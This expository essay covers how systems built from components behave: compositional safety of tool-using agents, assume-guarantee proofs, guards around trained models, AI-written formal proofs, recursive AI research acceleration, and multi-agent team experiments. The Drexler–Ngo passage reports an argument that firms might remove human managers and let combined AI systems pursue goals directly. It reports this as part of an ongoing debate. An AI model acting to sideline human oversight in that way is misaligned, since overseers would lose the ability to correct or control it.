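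For this reason the theorem does not fully support Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure. A posting tool that rejected medical records would repair it. The theorem does prove that testing what each component can do alone cannot guarantee a safe combination. It doesn't show how often safe components form an unsafe combination. Spera found AND-dependencies in 42.6% of 900 tool-using task sequences from two public benchmarks, but that figure includes harmless dependencies like the one in the travel example.

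Within the model, checking a particular combination is easy, because the time needed to compute a closure grows only in proportion to the size of the list of rules. Spera also suggests computing in advance every minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. An analyst can recognise such a set quickly by computing its closure, then removing each member in turn and computing the closure again. Spera is therefore mistaken in stating that this task is coNP-complete, which would mean that it probably has no fast method. The full list of minimal unsafe sets can be long. If *f* needed 30 capabilities and each had two alternative sources, the list would have 2³⁰ entries, over a billion, but checking one proposed system does not require the list. The hard part is knowing all the hyperedges, since the rules will not include an AND-dependency that nobody has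 thought of.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

By the late 1980s, computer-security researchers had found a subtler failure while studying noninterference, the property that secret inputs don't affect what the public can observe. Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have a version of this property and still leak secrets when connected.

A simplified form of his example has two servers, North and South. North receives secret reports from outside. Each server also sends the other a random number of secret messages, as likely to be odd as even. At the end of the day, each server publishes whether the total number of secret items it has sent and received is odd or even.

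North's word alone reveals nothing, because the random number of outgoing messages makes "odd" and "even" equally likely however many reports arrive. The same is true of South's word. But suppose that, apart from the reports North receives, the two servers are connected only to each other. If *r* is the number of reports and *m* the number of messages between the servers, North's total is *r* + *m* and South's is *m*, so the two words differ exactly when *r* is odd. With three reports and six messages, for example, North publishes "odd" for nine and South publishes "even" for six, and anyone who reads both words learns that the number of reports was odd.

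North's secrecy depended on nobody knowing whether *m* was odd or even, and South published which it was. A tester who examined either server alone would find no fault, because each word on its own is random.

McCullough also defined a stricter property, restrictiveness, and proved that connecting systems that have it produces a system that has it too. A designer who wants to combine secure systems can therefore require restrictiveness, although this rules out some components that meet only the weaker property.

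### Proofs with stated assumptions

In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Cliff Jones helped to develop in the early 1980s, the supplier of each component proves that the component behaves correctly if its neighbouring components meet certain conditions. Whoever connects the components then checks that the neighbours meet those conditions.

Take an online shop that sends requests to a payment service. Their suppliers have proved the following:

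- The payment service answers every request within one second, provided that it has never received more than 100 requests in a second.
- The shop sends at most 80 requests a second, provided that no answer has been late. If an answer is late, the shop sends the request again.

Each guarantee relies on the other, but the proof is not circular because it rests on the order in which the guarantees could fail. The payment service can be late only after the shop has sent too many requests, and the shop can send too many only after an answer has been late. Neither failure can happen first, so if the system starts with no requests waiting, neither ever happens.

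If a second shop with the same guarantee also used the payment service, the two shops could together send 160 requests a second, more than the service's limit of 100. Each of the three programs would pass its own tests, but an engineer can find the problem by adding two numbers from the written guarantees. The engineer can therefore predict something about the whole from knowledge of the parts, without running a simulation.

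The proof applies only while its assumptions hold. If a power cut stops the payment service for five seconds, the single shop will start repeating its requests. It will then send 80 new requests and 80 repeats a second, 160 in total, so answers may stay late even after the power returns. A different proof would have to cover recovery.

Written assumptions would also have exposed the telephone conflict. The guarantee for screening would be that Alice never reaches a blocked number, provided that the network connects each call to the phone she dialled. Forwarding breaks that condition. Calder and colleagues recommend formal descriptions partly because they force developers to state their assumptions, which often cause interactions when they are wrong or ambiguous.

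Assume-guarantee reasoning can handle the failure, in which both components are correct and neither breaks a guarantee, but only if someone has written down the necessary condition. The posting tool's guarantee would have to include the condition that nobody gives it confidential text, which the records tool could not meet. Spera cites this kind of failure as one reason to separate the capability theorem from assume-guarantee reasoning.

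### Components without a specification

Trained models usually lack such a written description. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) argue that developers train a component because they can't completely specify its ideal behaviour. If they could, they could run the specification as a program instead. Training therefore leaves gaps between what the developers wrote down and what they wanted. When the gaps of two components overlap, the components can interact in ways that neither developer considered.

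Altmann and colleagues attribute the problem to two approximations. Designers first split the intended behaviour of the whole into a goal for each agent, which loses some of the intention. Training then produces agents that meet those goals only most of the time. Even with perfect training, every agent could meet its own goal while the whole did something its designers did not want. In one of their simulations, two agents had to reach targets on opposite sides of a narrow passage. The researchers trained the agents separately, and each could observe its own position and nearest target but not the other agent. A plan that works for one agent alone requires the passage to be clear, but neither agent's goal included that condition.

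The payment proof also needs a guarantee that holds more than "most of the time". Suppose an AI agent replaces the shop's ordering program, and tests show that it stays within 80 requests in 9,999 seconds out of 10,000. If the lapses are independent, the chance of a whole day without one is 0.9999⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The proof depends on neither side being able to fail first, so it no longer works when the agent can exceed its limit first.

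Engineers of critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for trained models, whose inner workings are opaque.

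They recommend putting simpler, conventionally engineered guards around the model. In the example, a small program could hold back every request after the 80th in each second, including repeats. The shop's guarantee would then hold no matter what the agent did or how late the answers were, so the system could also recover from the power cut. Someone would only have to prove that the guard works, which is far easier than proving anything about the agent.

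But a guard can enforce only what it can check. Counting requests is simple, but judging whether a paragraph would identify a patient requires understanding language, so the guard might need a trained model of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the same difficulty for self-driving cars, where a guard may need AI to recognise other vehicles.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

For ordinary software, which does have exact rules, the main obstacle to proof used to be the amount of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and that verifying the CompCert compiler took about three.

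Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A library is a component that many programs share, for example to read images or compress files. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem, and Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

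The researchers started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source programs to try to make them crash. For each of 239 of its small test programs, they wrote a mathematical statement that the compiled program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs, and a program called Rocq checked every step. There are more than 2 to the power 500 million such inputs, so no tester could try them all. A proof can cover them all because it is based on the program's structure and doesn't require checking each possible state.

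The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

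The work on 123 libraries took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This is strong evidence that proofs now take much less work, but the two projects did not prove the same thing. The seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires. Most of the new proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, so a library could pass and still return wrong answers. The method also failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some that it could not prove.

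The guarantees apply to a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, but most servers use x86 processors and run many threads at once. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86.

Any such proof also covers only part of a system, and the rest can contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a version of zlib written and verified in Lean, a programming language in which developers can prove their programs correct. In 105 million runs, the verified code produced no memory errors. The attempt found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

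A no-crash proof is still useful to someone building a larger system because its conditions are explicit. For example, the larger program must call the library as the test program did, from a single thread, within a fixed memory budget and with an input under 64 megabytes. Even if the program meets every condition, the guarantee covers only the library. A decompression library can correctly expand a small file into an enormous one and so fill the disk of the service that called it. Proofs that neither bookseller's program could crash would not have stopped the price of the fly book from reaching $23 million. To rule out such outcomes, somebody has to state what the whole system must never do, then use guarantees about all the parts to prove that it never does it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing such specifications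 and choosing the right assumptions has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

Each proof also covers only one compiled version of a library, so it may no longer apply when an owner installs the next version. Few owners could have kept up with their suppliers' updates when each proof took 20 person-years. They could reasonably ask for a new proof with every update when proofs for more than a hundred libraries take a few weeks in total.

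## Models and measurements of technologies that improve by recombining their parts

Each new version of a component may need a new proof, but new versions are also how an assembled system improves. Nothing in the system has to rewrite itself, because people combine existing parts into something new, which becomes a part of later inventions. Arthur and Polak's working paper *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004, published in a journal in 2006) gives early radio as an example. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a vacuum tube, with other standard parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a steady wave, and the two helped make possible the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Transmitters, receivers and finally broadcasting followed. The triode itself did not change, but the growing stock of parts gave engineers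 more combinations to try.

### Circuits built from circuits

Arthur, an economist, and Polak, a computer scientist, simulated this process to see whether it could produce complicated technology from almost nothing. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn ones and zeros at their input pins into ones and zeros at their output pins. A truth table, which lists the output for every possible input, describes exactly what a circuit does. The simulation started with one kind of part, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It also had a fixed list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding numbers of up to eight binary digits (bits). At each step:

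1. The program picks between 2 and 12 existing components at random and wires them together at random, without loops.
2. It compares the truth table of the result with the needs on the list.
3. If the new circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job at lower cost, the program keeps it as a component for later steps.
4. The new circuit replaces the one it has beaten, including inside larger circuits that contain it.

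Most combinations were useless, but within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, the program had produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of needs, all relevant to addition, it found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. A circuit with an 8-bit adder's 16 inputs and 9 outputs could have any of more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ truth tables, and only one of them adds correctly, so a blind search would have had practically no chance of finding it.

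The program succeeded because simpler circuits along the way also met needs. One of these was the full adder, which adds three single bits. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Partly correct circuits also helped. One got two of the three output bits of a 2-bit sum right, and a later circuit contained it along with extra parts to correct the third. The method worked much less well when the needs were random truth tables, because a complicated random table has no simpler pattern to repeat. The choice of needs therefore strongly affects what evolves.

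Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution* describes long stretches of little progress, broken by bursts when a key circuit appeared. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon afterwards. The order also differed between runs. In one run the program found a circuit for logical implication before the simpler one for negation, and used it widely in later circuits until simpler parts replaced it.

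Better circuits also made older ones obsolete. When one circuit replaced another, some parts of the old circuit might have no other use. The program dropped them, which could leave their own parts unused in turn. Small waves of removal were common and large ones rare, and their frequency roughly followed a power law, falling in proportion to a fixed power of their size. Arthur and Polak saw this as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself into a state where one small change can set off a cascade of any size. The evidence for this is weak, because the network was always small, so the waves covered only a short range of sizes, and because other mechanisms can also produce power laws.

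Anyone could calculate exactly what each circuit did from its parts, so the circuits were logically predictable in McKenzie's sense. But nobody could predict from the NAND gate and the list of needs which circuit would appear next, because that depended on random draws. These circuits were still easier to predict than most assembled systems. Their wiring had no loops, so they could not produce the kind of feedback that drove up the price of the fly book. Replacing a circuit with another that had the same truth table also could not disrupt anything built on it, because the table fully described what the circuit did, and few real components have such a complete description.

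### How fast trial and error cuts costs

Engineers have known since a 1936 study of aircraft production that the cost of a product often falls by about the same percentage each time the total number produced doubles. A typical figure is 20%, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009, preprint of a 2011 article) offers an explanation based on how the parts of a design depend on each other.

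In their model, a technology has *n* components, and its cost is the sum of the component costs. Changing one component affects its own cost and the costs of *d* − 1 others. If a new battery requires a new casing and a new charger, for example, *d* = 3. Each attempt at improvement picks a component at random and draws new random costs for all *d* affected components. The inventor accepts the change only if their combined cost falls.

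When *d* = 1 and new costs are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a new draw has a 10% chance of being lower than a current cost of 0.1, and a 1% chance of being lower than a cost of 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls, and after *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*). When *d* = 3, three random costs have to be low together, so the chance of success falls with the cube of their combined cost, dropping to an eighth each time that cost halves.

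In general, after many attempts the cost *c* follows

*c* ∝ *t*⁻ᵅ, with α = 1/(γ*d*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and it equals 1 for the even draws described above. When each change affects more components, the exponent is smaller and improvement is slower.

| γ*d* | Exponent α | Cost after total attempts double | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
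|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1/2 | 71% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 1/3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 6 | 1/6 | 89% | 64 times as many |

An exponent of 1/3 gives a fall in cost close to the typical 20% per doubling. Suppose the first 1,000 attempts bring the cost of a device down to $100. Reaching $50 takes 8,000 attempts in all, $25 takes 64,000 and $12.50 takes 512,000. The first halving therefore takes 7,000 further attempts, and the third takes 448,000.

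The number of components does not appear in the exponent. A larger design takes longer to reach the trend but then improves at the same rate, if each change still affects only *d* components. May's stability condition is similar in that the risk of instability came from the number of connections per part rather than from size itself.

In most real designs, components differ in how many others they affect when changed. A component can become cheaper through any change that affects it, and the easiest of those changes determines how fast its cost falls. In the long run, the component whose cost falls most slowly accounts for most of the total cost and limits how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one, four components tied for slowest, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly because good luck with one offset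 bad luck with another. In a second design, a single component was slowest, and the total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when a rare improvement occurred.

The formula gave the right long-run average rate in each design, although nobody could have predicted which attempt would succeed. This coarse-grained prediction is less useful to a planner when the design has one bottleneck, because the technology may then stay far from the average trend for a long time.

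The typical 20% fall does not confirm the model, because different combinations of γ and *d* can produce the same exponent, and γ is hard to measure separately. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing how components are connected in real designs with how fast those designs have improved, but they did not do so. Attempts are also hard to count, so analysts use production or research spending as a proxy. Inventors rarely guess at random, and McNerney and colleagues expected an intelligent designer to do better than their formula predicts.

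The model also uses cost as its only measure of each change, so a reliable forecast of falling costs need not include any prediction of what the cheaper components will do together.

### Recursive improvement without a "self"

In McNerney and colleagues' model, cheaper technology does not help inventors make more attempts, but some real inventions are tools for inventing. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that in AI, the resulting feedback would more naturally run through ordinary research and development, spread over many separate systems. Writers on AI had often imagined it as recursive self-improvement, in which a single AI system repeatedly rewrites itself and gets better at doing so.

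Drexler described AI systems as services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translation. Developing new services is itself a service, and it consists of tasks that people can automate one by one:

choose a task → design a system → train it → test it → deploy it → collect feedback → upgrade it, and begin again

If a company builds a better program for testing AI systems, every system tested with it takes less time to develop, including the next design and training tools. Those tools then speed up work on a better testing program. The loop is recursive, but no program in it has to modify itself, and the people who choose the tasks can remain outside its fastest part. Drexler called the process "asymptotically recursive" because automation could eventually cover nearly all of the work without any one system taking it over. He still expected risks, including harmful emergent behaviour.

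In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he expected unified systems to outcompete services eventually. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified system. Many tasks are also hard to divide. To write his essay, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He also noted that structures learned in training had repeatedly outperformed structures that people designed. If many services need the same abilities, merging them is more efficient. And once human managers no longer improve on the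 advice they receive, a firm has a reason to remove them and let the combined system pursue the firm's goals directly.

The design-complexity model supports Drexler less than it first seems to, because it considers only random changes. If any change to a unified system could affect all of its parts, *d* would be as large as *n*, and random changes would almost never succeed. But developers train neural networks by calculating how to adjust billions of numbers together so that the result improves, and the model leaves out this kind of search. Modularity still helps where people or agents work by trial and error, such as when they swap a tool or rewrite a prompt.

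The economist Robin Hanson replied to the critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* with an argument about firms. Most economists now reject the once common prediction, also based on efficiency, that capitalism would end in a few giant companies. A firm gains from making something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a supplier contract would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. Hanson expected the same trade-off to limit the merging of AI services. He was right that efficiency can favour either form, but we can't infer from the history of firms how much cheaper it is to train one general model than many narrow ones.

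The AI systems of 2026 partly support both Ngo's and Drexler's views. Agents mostly run on large general models, as Ngo's argument would suggest. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that today's agents often specialise only superficially, through different prompts given to the same kind of general model. But these models work with separate tools in harnesses, and companies use them for one research task after another, much as Drexler described.

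### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, examine how AI might progress from roughly human-level ability (AGI) to surpassing the abilities of large human organisations (ASI). Two of the four pathways they describe involve systems assembled from components.

Many agents might form a collective that solves problems none of them could solve alone. A central planner might coordinate them, or they might trade services in a market. Human groups benefit from both working in parallel and specialising, but Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in current AI collectives to parallel work.

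The other pathway is recursive improvement. AI can help design better models and chips, or produce tools, proofs and training data that save effort later. Specialised agents may also free up resources for running more agents. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that a process feeds back into itself, so their account does not require a program that rewrites itself either.

They distinguish three forms of growth:

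- **Exponential growth** has a constant rate, so each doubling takes equally long. Their example is effective compute, a measure that combines hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, investment 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, which together make about 11 times. They round this down to 10.
- **Hyperbolic growth** has a rate that rises with the quantity itself, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. On paper, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date.
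- **S-shaped growth** starts slowly and speeds up, then levels off as shortages or other frictions take hold.

Recursive improvement can produce slowing, exponential or hyperbolic progress, depending on how quickly the tools improve compared with how quickly the problems get harder. A small addition to McNerney and colleagues' model shows why. With γ*d* = 3, each halving of the cost takes eight times as many attempts as the previous one. If each halving also lets inventors make eight times as many attempts per year, every halving takes the same time and progress is exponential. If it lets them make only five times as many, each halving takes 1.6 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though the tools keep getting better. If it lets them make ten times as many, each halving takes 0.8 times as long as the last. Infinitely many halvings would then fit into five times the time the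 first one took, which is hyperbolic growth.

Computer chips are a real example of a technology that has become harder to improve. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the exponential improvement known as Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company might be able to start running 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it moved computing power from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and factories would still need time to make better chips.

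*From AGI to ASI* lists seven possible frictions:

- AI developers may run out of good training data.
- Investment, energy or chip production may not keep pace.
- Today's neural networks may be the wrong method.
- Research may keep getting harder.
- Models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- Developers may lack tests that can judge superhuman work.
- Accidents, misuse or public opposition may lead to a deliberate slowdown.

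Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. The lack of tests matters especially for improvement by recombination. Arthur and Polak's program could build on its successes because a truth table showed exactly how close each new circuit came to meeting a need. A research system without such a test may keep a faulty part and build on it.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

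OpenAI has started to publish measurements of how much its agents contribute to its own research, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

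OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company had measured success until then. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It estimated the length of each task as the time a person would need. The results describe work that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of that work changed during the year. The success rate would rise if researchers became better at choosing suitable tasks, even with the same agents, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegated harder tasks of the same length.

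A success rate is also different from a gain in speed. Suppose tasks like these take up half of researchers' working time, agents complete 46% of them instantly, and nobody has to check the results. The researchers' work would then take 77% as long as before, so they would work about 1.3 times as fast. The time spent waiting for experiments would not shrink. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, as the slowest component does in McNerney and colleagues' model. It reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but added that its computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

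Two measurements also cannot show whether progress is compounding, with better agents speeding up the development of still better ones. In the next seven months, the two-to-four-hour rate would reach 69% if it gained another 23 percentage points, or 92% if it doubled again. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, levelling off at 100%, gives 71%. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so it will have to level off even if the agents improve faster and faster.

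Measurements of the models' overall abilities are more informative about this, and they show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolic curves and other curves to four measures of capability, then compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The evaluator METR studied progress at Anthropic in November and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

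METR estimated that AI caused 80% of this acceleration, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half after allowing for extra computing power. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵, where labour includes the work of AI agents. Doubling progress would require about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stayed the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubled. The same acceleration could therefore come from very different contributions by AI, depending on how much computing power the company added.

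Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a single improvement, such as the introduction of reasoning models, could also double the speed of progress once and leave it at the new level. If progress is compounding, its speed should keep rising as the agents improve, by more than added computing power can explain.

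## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Many possible causes vary at once in a deployed system, so watching it rarely shows which of them mattered. A company that runs better agents, for instance, usually adds computing power at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused its progress. An experimenter can change one feature of a system, hold the rest fixed and see how the whole responds. Groups of AI agents suit this method because, as Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues point out in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), their designers choose who can message whom, what each agent remembers and who acts first. If a collective pattern disappears when an experimenter shortens the agents' memories, for example, memory probably helped to cause it.

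### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when a team of agents does better than a single agent. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each made up of one AI model, one team structure and one benchmark (a standard set of tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five structures, which they call architectures:

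- A single agent does all the work in one sequence of steps.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- In a centralised team, an extra agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among three others and checks their results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents message each other.

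Every architecture had the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues also matched the amount of reasoning, at an average of 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) per trial, so that a team could not do better just by reasoning for longer. Messages between agents used some of these tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3, so the teams had fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn.

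The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each benchmark, and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
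| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, whereas independent teams cut the success rate on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Records of the runs suggest that this is because the financial tasks could be divided among agents, but each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while a second searched company filings and a third examined operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall.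 A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed any real work.

The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but few individual cases were close to that figure. Kim and colleagues found that the single agent's score was a better guide. Once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others seldom helped, though Workbench is a partial exception. Of their findings, this one held up best under stricter statistical tests. It also correctly predicted the outcome for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The results for individual configurations on those two benchmarks are imprecise, because each is based on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

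### Choosing a team and forecasting its score

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to predict the success rate of any configuration. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the numbers of agents and tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchange. To test the equation, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. It explained about 37% of the variance in success rates among the configurations left out of the fitting, that is, its squared errors were about 37% smaller than those from always guessing the average. A version with only ability, tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added about one percentage point.

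The same equation picked the best of the five architectures in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone and 20% expected from random choice.

An equation that predicts performance poorly can still be useful for choosing an architecture, because many of its errors cancel when architectures are compared. Suppose it predicts 50% for a single agent and 60% for a centralised team, but the tasks are unusually hard and the real figures are 20% and 30%. Both predictions are wrong by 30 points, yet the centralised team is still the right choice. Whatever makes a benchmark hard tends to make it hard for every architecture, and the resulting shared error lowers the explained variance without changing the ranking.

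The 87% applies to new configurations on familiar benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark and predicted its success rates from the other five, the equation's predictions were poor. A rule that picks whichever architecture did best in a benchmark's other configurations would be a more demanding comparison than random choice. On PlanCraft, this rule would choose the single agent and would often be right.

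Errors stop cancelling when they differ between architectures, and they did differ when Kim and colleagues tested the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would do best with each model, scoring 56% on BrowseComp-Plus. The hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralised or decentralised team beat each of them. The forecasts for all five architectures were reasonably accurate in this test, with an average error of about 8 percentage points, but the predicted best architecture was wrong for all three models. The models also had the same score on the index of general ability, a score above the range used to fit the equation. The equation therefore predicted that each would score 52% as a single agent, but they scored 45%, 36% and 34%.

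### How errors multiply

A team can fail more often than its members. Suppose that *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, that their errors are independent, and that any one error spoils the result. All of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Ten agents with an error rate of 5% fail 40% of the time, eight times as often as one agent.

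This result depends on how the team combines its members' work. Suppose three agents each make an error 5% of the time, independently of one another. If any error spoils the result, the team fails 14.3% of the time. If they all answer the same question and the majority wins, it fails only 0.7% of the time, because at least two agents must be wrong together. If the agents are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the team fails 5% of the time in either case. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) therefore includes the correlation between two checkers' mistakes when proving limits on how far a second approval can suppress errors.

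Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates. When any error spoils the result, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent, and the independent teams had three agents. Single agents in the study also failed 53.4% of the time overall, so even a team that always failed would have failed less than twice as often.

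The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" measures, which use the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The formula corresponds instead to the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the overall success rates, this ratio is 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

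The trace-level factor was also a weak predictor of success. With the other measures in the equation, neither the factor itself nor its combination with the number of tools had a statistically significant effect, although its combination with the single agent's score did. Each architecture has one value of the factor for all six benchmarks, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

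A breakdown of the errors by type is better evidence that checking helps. Agents in independent teams lost track of needed information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams, where the orchestrator reviewed the results. But coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at rates of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Tests of single agents would not reveal these errors, because an agent working alone cannot make them.

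### Conventions that no agent chose

The teams in the scaling study all had a shared task. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, asked whether agents would develop common habits without any goal for the group. *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. Their experiment is a naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people come to share words:

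1. A program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The next time an agent plays, its prompt lists the choices and scores from its last five games.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It does not mention a population, and no agent gains anything from agreement across the whole group.

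With each of the four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents nevertheless came to choose the same letter. This took about 15 rounds of play across the population, or somewhat longer with the oldest model, Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. An existing mathematical model of the naming game predicts this emergent agreement, and the agents' success rates closely followed the curve it predicts.

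The model also predicts that each letter should win equally often, but some letters won far more often than others, even with language models whose agents showed no preference in their first game. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler version with only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. It chose M 48.7% of the time in the second game, averaged over the possible results of the first, and 56.3% of the time in the third.

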